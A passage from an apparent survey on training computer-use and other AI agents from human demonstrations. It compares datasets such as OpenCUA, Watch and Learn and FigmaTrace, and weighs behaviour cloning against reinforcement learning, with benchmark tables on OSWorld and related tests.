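For *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues recorded people researching questions in a specially built browser, then trained GPT-3 to browse the same way by predicting their searches, clicks and quotations. The team then used people's preferences between answers to improve the results.

The internet holds far more footage of people using computers than anyone could record on purpose, but the videos don't show which keys and mouse buttons were pressed. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues logged the inputs of people playing Minecraft, trained a model to infer each action from the frames around it, and used that model to label a much larger collection of online videos. They then trained an agent to play by imitating the actions in the labelled videos. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one because the later frames show its result.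 If a menu is closed in one frame and open in the next, somebody probably clicked on it.

*Mind2Web*, by Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), contains 2,350 recorded tasks on 137 real websites, with an average of about seven steps per task.

### One pipeline from recording to agent

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of the process in *OpenCUA* and have released their tools, models and much of their data. Their public dataset, AgentNet, has 22,625 tasks in more than 140 applications and 190 websites, averaging 18.6 steps each.

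1. A program on the annotator's own computer records the screen, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. The annotator writes down the goal of the task and can edit the recording before submitting it.
2. Software reduces the thousands of raw signals in a typical task to a short list of actions. It keeps only the start and end of a mouse movement, merges key presses into typed text, and turns a combination such as Ctrl and C into a single action.
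3. The software pairs each action with a screenshot from just before it.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes the reasoning for each step.
5. A model that can read images learns to predict the reasoning and the action from the goal, recent screenshots and earlier actions.

In the third stage, the frame just before a click shows the cursor already on the right button, so a model could learn to click wherever the cursor is. It would do well on recordings but fail when it had to move the cursor itself, much like the network that braked when the brake light was on. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues go back to before the mouse started moving and take the last frame that looked different.

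The fourth stage uses Claude in three roles. As a reflector, it compares the screenshots before and after each step to judge whether the step was correct and necessary. As a generator, it writes the reasoning, given the recorded action and a red marker showing where the person clicked. As a summarizer, it rewrites vague goals and scores each recording.

The model isn't trained to reproduce steps that the reflector rejects, but the reasoning at later steps can mention them. If an annotator who wants to insert a table in a slide opens the wrong menu and closes it again, the model can learn to notice and close the wrong menu without learning to open it. Earlier projects had asked annotators for flawless recordings. Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement because, as the theory of imitation would also suggest, flawless recordings give an agent no practice in recovering from mistakes.

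The annotators supplied the actions and wrote down what they wanted to achieve, but they did not explain any individual step. Claude generated those explanations. Wang and colleagues paid the annotators about $20,000, or a little under 90 cents a task, and Claude's reasoning cost about 60 cents a task.

### What the reasoning and the extra data added

Wang and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model from 2024. The table gives success rates on OSWorld.

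| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning in the training data, then long reasoning with reflection | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| Training on one level of detail in the reasoning, then on a mixture of three | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| Same trained model, acting without a written thought, then with one | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 7,000 Ubuntu recordings, then 10,000 plus 17,000 from Windows and macOS | 9.8% | 18.5% |

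None of these rows compares training with reasoning to training without it. For that comparison, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attempt in which they trained an agent on about 27,000 recordings containing only screenshots and actions. The agent succeeded at 4.4% of tasks, and they conclude that actions alone are of limited use even in large numbers. The later recipe reached 18.5%, but it also changed how the agent sees its history and what other data it learns from, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the reasoning.

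The first row is a cleaner test, and it shows a modest gain of 3.8 points from reflective reasoning. That is only slightly larger than the variation between OSWorld runs. Three runs of a finished 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA model, with a limit of 15 steps, ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%. Part of the gain may also come from the knowledge of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model that could itself operate a computer, and not from the human recordings.

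The third row fits what Liu, Wang and colleagues found in simulated household tasks, where training with reasoning mostly taught models to act directly from the prompt. An OpenCUA agent that skips the written thought still succeeds at 16.9% of tasks, so most of what it learned doesn't depend on writing out its reasoning before it acts. The remaining difference of 1.6 points could be due to chance.

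Adding data helped more than any change to the reasoning. Training on nearly four times as many recordings almost doubled the success rate, although some of the added recordings came from Ubuntu, the system used in the test.

The full training recipe greatly improved larger models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed 3.9% of tasks before training and 34.8% after training with about 40,000 human recordings. OpenCUA-72B reached 45.0%, the best result for an open model at the time. Its training also included 8,000 runs by an agent built on OpenAI's o3, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of human demonstrations alone.

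Wang and colleagues also tested agents on 100 recorded tasks from Windows and macOS, accepting several possible actions at each step. The small OpenCUA-7B got 75.2% of these steps right, and OpenAI's computer-use agent got 73.1%. But when the two agents ran on their own on OSWorld, with a limit of 100 steps, OpenAI's agent scored 31.4% and OpenCUA-7B scored 26.6%. The step score favoured OpenCUA-7B because its training data came from the same collection as the test. OpenCUA-7B also stopped at the right moment in only 44.3% of the recorded tasks, compared with 80.0% for OpenAI's agent, which matters because an agent that keeps acting after finishing a task can undo its own work.

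### A few experts and many random walks

Recording people is slow, so several teams have tried to use fewer recordings. In *ScaleCUA*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) combined about 4,000 goal-directed recordings by experts with 15,000 sequences from a program that explored software by choosing actions at random. They had first tried language models as explorers, but the models kept to similar paths. The random program reached many more screens, although its sequences had no goal for an agent to learn.

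Adding these random sequences to public training data raised a 3-billion-parameter model from 7.9% to 8.5% on OSWorld and from 8.4% to 14.3% on a set of web tasks. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison for the expert recordings, so it is unclear how much the experts contributed. They describe expert recordings as higher quality but too expensive to collect at scale.

A rough comparison with OpenCUA suggests that purposeful recordings matter. Both teams trained Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but OpenCUA used about ten times as many new human recordings. With a limit of 50 steps on OSWorld, OpenCUA's version completed 34.1% of tasks and ScaleCUA's completed 17.7%. The recipes differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the recordings. ScaleCUA also targeted more platforms, and its results varied widely: 47.4% on web tasks, 30.6% on Android, 24.2% on Windows and 7.1% on macOS.

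In most tests, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data and flattened once the model had about three quarters of the data. But performance on web tasks kept improving almost linearly.

### Actions recovered from tutorial videos

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, applied the idea behind Video PreTraining to ordinary software. Their labelling model sees two consecutive screenshots and predicts the action between them:

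âₜ = f(oₜ, oₜ₊₁),

where oₜ and oₜ₊₁ are the screens before and after. They trained it on more than 600,000 transitions that a program had produced by operating live web pages, and then ran it on 53,125 YouTube tutorials for 69 applications.

On held-out transitions, the labelling model got the whole action right 91.7% of the time, including the position of a click or the text typed. TongUI, an earlier method that prompts a general computer-use agent to label the same videos, was right 72.3% of the time. If errors were independent, all the labels in a ten-step recording would be right about 42% of the time at the higher accuracy and 4% at the lower. The test transitions came from web pages, so the labels may be less accurate on desktop software.

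Song and colleagues used the results in two ways. First, they searched for tutorials relevant to each OSWorld task and put up to three in the prompt, with reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the success rates.

| Examples in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Frames only | 18.4% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Frames and actions | 20.1% | 23.0% | 44.4% |
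| Frames, actions and synthesized rationales | 22.0% | 24.3% | 45.5% |

The gains are small. Claude's 1.6-point gain is about six tasks, which is within the spread of OpenCUA's repeated runs. But all three models follow the same pattern, and frames without actions helped none of them. Randomly chosen tutorials left o3's score unchanged at 21.8%, so the agent needed an example of the task at hand, not just a longer prompt.

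Fine-tuning on all the videos produced a larger gain, at least for a model that was new to the work.

| Model and test | No fine-tuning | TongUI's labels | Watch and Learn's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B on OSWorld | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B on Windows tasks | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

Training on the same videos helped or harmed a model depending on which method labelled them. Qwen, which started with almost no skill at using computers, improved even with poor labels. UI-TARS, which its developers had already trained to use computers, got worse with TongUI's labels. TongUI uses UI-TARS as the labeller, so the model was learning from its own guesses.

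Song and colleagues describe this fine-tuning data as screens and actions, without reasoning. Qwen's 11-point rise is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that actions alone teach an agent very little. It doesn't directly contradict OpenCUA's 4.4%, because the base models, recordings and training methods all differed, but it makes that figure look less like a general limit.

Tutorials would also be a natural source of human rationales, because presenters usually explain what they are doing. However, the method uses the video's frames and title, and Gemini writes the reasons. None of these experiments compared Gemini's reasons with the presenter's.

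### Designers at work

Most of the tasks so far have a result that a program can check, but some tasks in *FIGMATRACE* (Deshpande, Fujinuma and colleagues, 2026), such as turning a sketch into a polished page, have no single right answer. The paper describes more than 200 hours of recorded work in Figma, an application for designing websites and apps, by designers with at least two years' experience using it.

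Sessions lasted up to four and a half hours, far too long to train on in one piece. Deshpande and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash to divide them into phases in which the designer had a single purpose, such as gathering references or building reusable components. For comparison, they cut the same sessions whenever a segment reached the maximum length. They trained the models on actions without reasoning. The table shows how often Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, got the next step right in tests outside Figma.

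| Test | Before training | Cut by phase | Cut by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Odyssey (phone tasks across several apps) | 44.0% | 53.7% | 40.0% |
| AndroidControl (phone tasks) | 82.7% | 99.1% | 67.3% |
| Mind2Web, smaller view of the page | 69.3% | 70.7% | 69.3% |
| Mind2Web, larger view | 65.3% | 68.7% | 70.0% |
| VideoGUI, with an instruction for each step | 65.3% | 71.3% | 70.0% |
| VideoGUI, open-ended | 26.0% | 19.3% | 21.3% |

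After training on recordings cut into segments by length, the model performed worse on average than before. When a segment starts in the middle of an action, the goal is missing, so the model learns to click without learning what the clicks are for. The way researchers divide a long trace can therefore determine whether training on it helps.

At least some of the model's improvement on AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey is practice in giving answers in the expected form, which recordings from almost any application might have provided. Deshpande and colleagues checked every item that the model newly got right. On AndroidControl, the untrained model had either given no coordinates or picked a completely wrong element. On GUI-Odyssey, it had sometimes given positions in the wrong units. The 99.1% on AndroidControl therefore doesn't mean that designers taught the model to use a phone.

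Only the last row measures whether the model can decide what to do without instructions, and its score fell there. One other model's score also fell slightly, while two others' rose. These results suggest that the recordings taught the models where to click more reliably than what to do next.

On the creative applications in ScreenSpot-Pro, the model's score rose from 29.3% to 36.7%, but ScreenSpot-Pro measures only whether a model can find a described button or icon on the screen. Skilled designers were recorded so that agents would make better designs, and whether agents trained on these sessions do so remains untested.

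### Familiar and unfamiliar software

In *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) built AndroidControl as a training set of 15,283 demonstrations on Android phones and fine-tuned models on increasing amounts of it. In apps that also appeared in the training data, performance rose fast enough that collecting more demonstrations looked workable. In unfamiliar apps it rose much more slowly, and the team doubted that more data alone would be enough, particularly when the agent received only a general goal and had to work out the steps.

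The scores from 2024 are out of date. Gemma 4, an open model, gets 87.3% of steps right in the version of AndroidControl that Deshpande and colleagues used, without any training on their data. The dataset has also been public for two years, so newer models may have trained on it, and it is no longer a reliable test of how agents handle unfamiliar apps.

OpenCUA provides a newer test across operating systems. Agents trained on Ubuntu recordings did better on Ubuntu tasks, and those trained on Windows and macOS recordings did better on Windows tasks, but each kind of data improved scores on both benchmarks. The gap between the two groups of agents was smaller on the Windows benchmark, which shares some applications with OSWorld, the Ubuntu benchmark. Wang and colleagues infer that knowledge of an application carries over even when the operating system looks different.

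Together with the FigmaTrace results, this supports a less pessimistic view than the one from 2024, but only about finding and operating controls, a skill that transfers fairly well. Planning transfers less well in the one open-ended test here, which agrees with the earlier finding about general goals. Models can also pick up habits from such data. After training on FigmaTrace, Qwen3.8-27B tended to ignore targets in the browser's toolbar and click near the middle of the screen, where the canvas is in Figma.

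### What goes wrong in a recording

OpenCUA's recorder logs the screen, mouse and keyboard, but not where the person looks, so someone who checks a total before pressing "Save" leaves the same record as someone who doesn't. Input logs also contain nothing while a person waits for a page to load. Deshpande and colleagues insert an "observe" step every two seconds in any gap longer than four seconds, and keep it if at least 2% of the screen changed. This captures time spent waiting for the computer, but not time spent thinking, because the screen stays still.

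In the Figma sessions, 95% of the recorded actions were stray mouse movements or hovering. The team removed most of these, along with any action that changed less than 0.05% of the pixels. A filter like this probably also deletes some steps that matter, such as copying text, which changes almost nothing on the screen but is needed to make sense of a later paste. The trained model sometimes clicked the same spot twice in a row where the person had moved on. Deshpande and colleagues attribute this to accidental clicks left in the data, but the copycat problem would produce the same behavior.

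Human demonstrations can include actions the agent cannot perform. A designer uses the whole keyboard and mouse, while the FigmaTrace agents control a browser through a fixed set of commands, so the researchers had to map each human action by hand to the closest command. Watch and Learn allows six types of action: click, release, scroll, type, wait and move. These don't include keyboard shortcuts, so the labeller cannot correctly label the action when a presenter uses one to save a file.

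Human demonstrations can also be slower than necessary. Wang and colleagues note that their annotators may not have known the quickest method, such as a shortcut or a short script. An agent that copies them learns the slower method, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. The agents in their study reopened a closed browser tab with one shortcut in some runs and by searching through the history menu in others, which is harder and can fail.

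Liu and colleagues warn that existing recordings can become obsolete when software updates move buttons and rename menus. Even tiny changes can affect whether an agent succeeds. Wang and colleagues ran one of their agents 16 times on each task with its randomness switched off, so that only details such as the system date differed. It completed 20.1% of tasks in a single run, but 38.6% in at least one of the 16 runs.

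Annotators for AgentNet had to avoid private information, and reviewers rejected any recording that contained it. This protects the annotators, but it leaves few examples in the training data of logging in, paying or handling personal records, where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Where the leading agents stand

Open models trained mainly on recordings are now far behind the leaders. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports a score of 83.4% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld, compared with 45.0% for OpenCUA-72B a year earlier on a corrected version of the same benchmark. The OSWorld-Pro benchmark divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and checks the agent's progress through them, and Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on it. Demonstrations should help with some of its remaining failures, since Dong finds that models still misplace clicks and take actions unrelated to the subgoal.

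Developers now use a successor, OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 reports scores of 72.6% for the new model, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. A month earlier, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported 73% for Sai, an agent from Simular. OpenAI has since released another generation, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use.

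It is not publicly known how much the best computer-use agents rely on recordings of people. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these agents' training data and development methods were closed, and Liu and colleagues wrote that the user-interface data used to train most general models was closed too. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could be true whether the model was trained on millions of human demonstrations or very few. The gap between open and closed agents is therefore not evidence for or against training on human traces.

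## Human demonstrations compared with the model's own attempts

Instead of recording more people, a developer can train an agent on its own attempts at tasks. A human recording contains the actions a person chose in situations that person reached, while the agent's attempts contain actions it was already fairly likely to take in situations it reached itself, including bad ones. Researchers call data from the agent's attempts on-policy, because it comes from the policy being trained. The source matters because the two kinds of data change the model in different ways.

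### Two objectives and three actions

Behaviour cloning minimizes the forward divergence from people to the model,

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/π(a)),

where p(a) is how often people take action a and π(a) is the model's probability for it. The sum weights each action by how often people take it, so the target is the same whatever the model did before.

On-policy reinforcement learning draws the actions from the model instead. It minimizes

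L = −E[A(a) log π(a)], with a drawn from π,

where A is the action's advantage over the model's other attempts in the same situation.

Suppose an agent has edited a document and can save with a keyboard shortcut, save through the menu, or close the window and lose the work. The people in the recordings usually save through the menu.

| Action | Model before training | People, and the model after cloning | Model after reinforcement learning |
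|---|---|---|---|
| Save with the shortcut | 60% | 9% | 85% |
| Save through the menu | 10% | 90% | 14% |
| Close without saving | 30% | 1% | 1% |

Both trained models save the document 99% of the time, but cloning changed the model far more. The divergence from the original model to the cloned one is 1.94 (with natural logarithms), compared with 0.78 for the model that learned from its own attempts. The last column is idealized because it assumes that training takes probability from the failing action and keeps the ratio between the other two actions' probabilities the same.

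The reverse divergence, KL(π‖p), weights each action by how often the model takes it. The choice of direction matters when a model can't match people exactly. Suppose people use the shortcut 49.5% of the time, use the menu 49.5% of the time, and lose their work 1% of the time. One model takes each of these actions a third of the time, and another uses the shortcut 98% of the time and takes the other two actions 1% of the time each.

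| Model | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Picks each action equally often | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Almost always uses the shortcut | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The model that loses a third of its documents scores better on forward divergence because it does everything people commonly do, while the other scores better on reverse divergence because it almost never does anything people avoid. A simulator of office workers needs to reproduce both methods of saving, but an assistant needs only one that works.

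### Forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether moving a model further from its starting point damages it. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings each for reinforcement learning and supervised training, then tested the models on unrelated abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the old ones almost unchanged. Supervised models that did equally well on the new task lost much more of their old abilities, especially after training on mathematics.

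To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. If the digit was even, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so the network could score perfectly in many different ways. The divergence between the original and the trained network predicted how much it forgot, whichever training method they had used (R² = 0.96). The relation was weaker in the language models (R² = 0.71).

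Supervised training on the set of perfect answers closest to what the network already did caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. So the reduction in forgetting comes from the data rather than the algorithm.

A person's habit of saving through the menu is like one arbitrary set of correct answers. If the model only needs to save the document, teaching it that habit changes it greatly for no benefit. A model meant to simulate people has to learn the habit, so its developer can't avoid the large change and should check what other abilities the model has lost.

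### A changed rule

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when the task changes after training. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, a card game like the Game of 24 and following directions through city streets. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation.

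| What changed in the test | Before further training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture cards count as 11, 12 and 13, not 10 (games won) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Turns are "left" and "right", not compass directions (steps correct) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Routes are in other cities, not New York (routes completed) | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

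A score of 1.3% is far worse than guessing among a few turns, probably because the supervised model had learned to answer with compass directions whatever the instructions said. This failure may come from training on a single rule, and examples covering both kinds of directions might have prevented it. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also traces the gap to the training data and tries to close it by filtering the examples. It cites cases in which supervised training on a stronger model's answers matched or beat reinforcement learning.

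When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, every reinforcement learning run on the card game failed, because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program couldn't score. Reinforcement learning also failed when the model had been fine-tuned too much, because it could not stop the model from following the old rule.

Demonstrations are most useful for actions the model would hardly ever try, such as leaving the shop in Customer-R1. If saving through the menu were the only method that worked, and the model chose it once in a thousand attempts, it would need about a thousand attempts to see its first success, while a single recording would show it that method.

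### Eighteen human examples and thousands of attempts

An agent can also use its own successes without any change to its parameters. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a small collection of human examples and let it attempt training tasks. Whenever it succeeded, they added the whole trace, including the model's plan and reasoning, to the collection. At each step of a new task, the agent retrieved the most similar examples.

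They tested this on household tasks in the text world ALFWorld, on database queries, and on Wordcraft, a game of combining elements to make new ones. The table gives success rates.

| Examples in the collection | ALFWorld | Database queries | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only (18, 10 and 4) | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Human examples and all the agent's successes | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Best selection of examples | 93% | 82% | 72% |

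The ALFWorld agent reached 84% after 100 of the full run's 3,500 training tasks. The larger GPT-4o scored 88% with only the human examples, so using the agent's own successes helped about as much as using a better model.

This is good evidence that an agent's own successes are useful, but not that one of them is more useful than a human example. Sarukkai and colleagues compared 18 human traces with the same 18 plus a far larger number of the agent's own. They did not collect thousands of human traces, which would have been expensive. The comparison also doesn't show what the 18 human traces contributed. The agent had plenty of successes to collect because it already solved 73% of tasks, whereas an agent that solved almost none would have had little to add. The method also needs a program that can tell success from failure.

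Some successes made the agent worse. A trace can reach the goal despite a bad decision along the way, and later attempts may copy that decision. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore scored each trace by the results of the tasks that used it:

Q = Σ oᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ,

where fᵢ is how often the agent retrieved the trace during task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. A trace that the agent retrieved four times in a successful task and six times in a failed one has a Q of 0.4. Keeping the trace with the highest score for each training task raised success on Wordcraft from 64% to 72%. The same calculation would work for human traces, whose successful sessions also contain bad steps.

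These gains seem to conflict with the results of SkillsBench, a test of written procedures covered in the next section. In that test, procedures that models wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average.

### Trying what the expert didn't do

A recording shows what happened after the expert's action, but not what would have happened after any other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, fill in some of the missing outcomes:

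1. Take a situation from an expert's trace.
2. Have the model propose several actions that differ from the expert's.
3. Carry out each of them and record the next screen or message.
4. Train the model on these outcomes as well as on the expert's actions.

No reward is necessary. If the agent enters an impossible date while booking a flight, the error message is the lesson.

In the first version of the training, called implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict what each action leads to. For a situation s, an action a and the next situation s′, the loss is

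L = −Σ log π(s′ | s, a).

The model then learns the expert's actions by ordinary behaviour cloning. In the other version, self-reflection, the model compares the expert's action with its own alternatives and explains why the expert's was better. It then learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action. This explanation is a synthesized rationale, but it rests on more evidence than most because it draws on the observed results of the alternatives.

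Both versions beat plain imitation in eight environments, including websites, tool use and long planning tasks. They could match or beat it with half the expert data or less, and they were a better starting point for reinforcement learning. The experts in such datasets may be people or stronger models, so the result isn't specific to human demonstrations.

The method covers fewer states than DAgger because the agent tries its own actions only one step away from the expert's path. It learns what a wrong click does, but gets no practice acting ten clicks after a mistake. Self-reflection also depends on the expert being right. A shopper simulator trained this way would learn to justify every abandoned basket, even when the shopper had no reason for leaving it.

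Self-distillation starts from demonstrations but trains only on what the model writes. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the task and a demonstration, while the student sees only the task. The student writes an answer, the teacher calculates how probable it would have found each word, and training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. With x for the task and d for the demonstration, the quantity to minimize is the reverse divergence

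KL(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, d)).

In the saving example, a model that has just read a demonstration of the menu might use the menu 45% of the time, use the shortcut 53% and close without saving 2%. The student would learn to save before closing and could keep using the shortcut. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that this method taught new skills better than ordinary supervised training and caused much less forgetting.

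The method works only if the model can make good use of a demonstration in its prompt. The method also can't supply missing information, such as the refund clerk's phone calls, to a student that sees only the form.

### A light start for a computer-use agent

*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used demonstrations only for the initial training of a computer-use agent. The agent was fine-tuned on about 1,000 traces, compared with the roughly 40,000 human recordings used to train one of the OpenCUA models. The traces taught it the full set of mouse and keyboard actions and a fixed way of reasoning, which includes checking the result before stopping. Other models, including OpenCUA, produced the traces instead of people, and the reasoning was written afterwards to fit the actions. Some human skill may still have reached the new agent through OpenCUA.

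Nearly everything else came from practice. A language model wrote tens of thousands of tasks, each with a program to check the result, and the agent attempted them in simulated computers. Training then used the attempts in two ways:

- The agent learned to repeat its successes, after another model had removed the redundant steps. Tasks that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed received the most attempts.
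- For a failure, the team found the first step at which it departed from a successful attempt at the same or a similar task. The agent learned to prefer the better action there, and to stop and reconsider if it had already made the mistake.

Learning to reconsider gives the agent practice in recovering from its own mistakes without asking a person what to do. The 32-billion-parameter agent scored 56.7% on OSWorld, compared with 41.0% for the Qwen model it started from and 45.0% for OpenCUA-72B. That was the best result for an open model in January 2026, though the leading agents have since scored far higher. The comparison with OpenCUA doesn't show that training on a model's own attempts works better than training on human recordings, because OpenCUA started from an older model.

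The same agent got worse at answering general questions about images, and its score on the MMMU test fell from 78.1% to 68.1%. Xue and colleagues blame the general-purpose examples in the training data. Those examples contained no long reasoning, whereas the Qwen model normally reasoned at length, and its answers became about 30% shorter after training. When they trained OpenCUA-72B with the same examples, its MMMU score hardly changed. As in the findings on forgetting, examples that suit one model can damage another that works differently.

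### Robot demonstrations that people mostly didn't make

*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, November 2026) compares demonstrations with an agent's own experience. A recent model, GPT-6 Astra, controlled a simulated two-armed robot on the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. In some runs, the model first received a demonstration of the task, either as 16 images or as a text record of the movements. In another, it could use a library of operations, such as grasping and inserting, that a coding agent had written and then revised over five rounds of practice.

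| What the model received | Score out of 100 | Tasks completed | Dropped objects | Empty grasps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.0 | 31.0% | 26 | 47 |
| Images of a demonstration | 39.9 | 35.8% | 20 | 50 |
| Text record of a demonstration | 35.2 | 29.0% | 17 | 53 |
| Self-built library | 37.0 | 26.3% | 22 | 33 |

Wang and colleagues ran each condition once, on 111 episodes. They estimate that a score from a single run has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so none of the differences in the first column is convincing. The library also isn't an independent alternative to demonstrations, because the coding agent used them to write the library's first version.

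The demonstrations did change what the robot did. In one task, it has to flip a tile and add it to a row, which a single arm can't do. Without a demonstration, the model never passed the tile to the other arm. With one, it had the right plan and copied the handover, but it then pushed the tile in with the wrong grip, knocked over the row and scored zero.

These demonstrations provide little evidence about human traces, because people probably made few of them. Wang and colleagues took them from *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026), which says that a scripted program produced the simulated demonstrations and that people operated only the real robots. Some of the simulated ones may still have come from people, because *RoboDojo* (2026), which describes the benchmark, says that people in virtual-reality headsets can record the tasks that are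 too hard to automate.

The evidence on whether a demonstration helps GPT-6 Astra is contradictory. In tests by Guo and colleagues, one demonstration raised success on RoboDojo from 35.7% to 47.2%. But in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), success on 340 matched episodes fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration was given as images and arm positions, and to 12.9% when it was given as a text description.

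The format may explain the difference. Guo and colleagues translated each demonstration into their agent's commands, and added the effect of each command and a synthesized rationale for it. Wang and colleagues left the plans out. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the model they tested may have copied positions from a scene where the objects stood elsewhere. Running the same demonstrations with and without the rationales, in one control system, would show whether the rationales made the difference.

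### Go and Diplomacy

Two board games show how much the value of human data depends on the aim. In Go, one player wins and the other loses, and the rules determine which. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned from records of human games before practising against themselves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and 89 to 11 against a later version that had also started from human games.

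The team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train, so better prediction of human moves did not mean stronger play.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies at the same time and need one another's support. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, without human data, to play the version in which players can't send messages. It was superhuman when only two countries played. In the full game, it did well among copies of itself but poorly among agents that had learned from people, because the copies had developed habits of cooperation that the other agents didn't share.

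A year later, largely the same team kept the practice games but added a penalty for moving away from human play. The agent maximizes

E[Q(a)] − λ KL(π‖p),

where Q(a) is the expected result of move a, p is a model of human play and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then gives each move a probability proportional to p(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose three moves 60%, 39% and 1% of the time, the moves are worth 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and λ is 0.1. The agent would always choose the third move without the penalty, but with it the agent chooses the moves about 35%, 61% and 4% of the time, mostly playing the better of the two moves that people usually choose. The third move's higher value may hold only if the other players behave like copies of the agent.

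In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two agents trained this way scored higher on average than everyone else who played more than two games. An agent trained without human data scored well below them.

Saving a document resembles Go, because a program can check the result and nobody else has to understand the method. Selling to customers is closer to Diplomacy. The matchmaking agent that practised on overly eager simulated parents would have the same trouble as a Diplomacy agent that had only played itself, and it would need records of how real parents respond.

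## Records of people at work and the corrections they give to agents

A record of skilled work can help an agent even if the agent never imitates it. Researchers can compare the person's record with the agent's and write down the useful differences as advice. The corrections people give while supervising an agent are also useful, because they show where the agent went wrong and what the people wanted instead.

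### People and agents in the same competitions

On Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, people build models to predict hidden answers, and many publish successive versions of their code. For *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 4,465 of these histories from 134 competitions. They also ran two agents, both using the small model GPT-5.4 mini, on seven of the competitions. Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, repeatedly revises a single working copy, while MLEvolve builds a tree of candidate programs and keeps several branches under development.

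Each saved version of the code is one step in a trace. For each change between versions, the researchers recorded what it did, its apparent purpose, its size and its effect on the score. GPT-5.4 mini labelled a sample of the changes, and the researchers trained two small Qwen models on those labels to label the rest. A human check confirmed 81 of 100 purpose labels. These labels are models' guesses from the code, and the traces don't include the competitors' own reasons.

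People divided their edits among data, validation, models and ensembles, which combine several models' predictions. Codex mostly adjusted its submission, often by reweighting the models already in its ensemble, while MLEvolve mostly altered the model it already had. In the table, a change of direction is an edit that replaces the underlying model, data representation, training objective or validation method. A return is a version that resembles an earlier version more than it resembles the one just before it, after the code has clearly changed in between. The human figures in the last two rows are for the higher-ranked competitors.

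| | People | Codex | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that change direction | 25% | 9% | 58% |
| Versions that return to an earlier approach | 9.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Drops in score later recovered | 79.4% | 89.0% | 41.1% |

When top competitors went back to an earlier version, they ended up with a better score than that version more than three quarters of the time. Codex was good at regaining a lost score, but it did this through further adjustments and almost never returned to an idea it had dropped.

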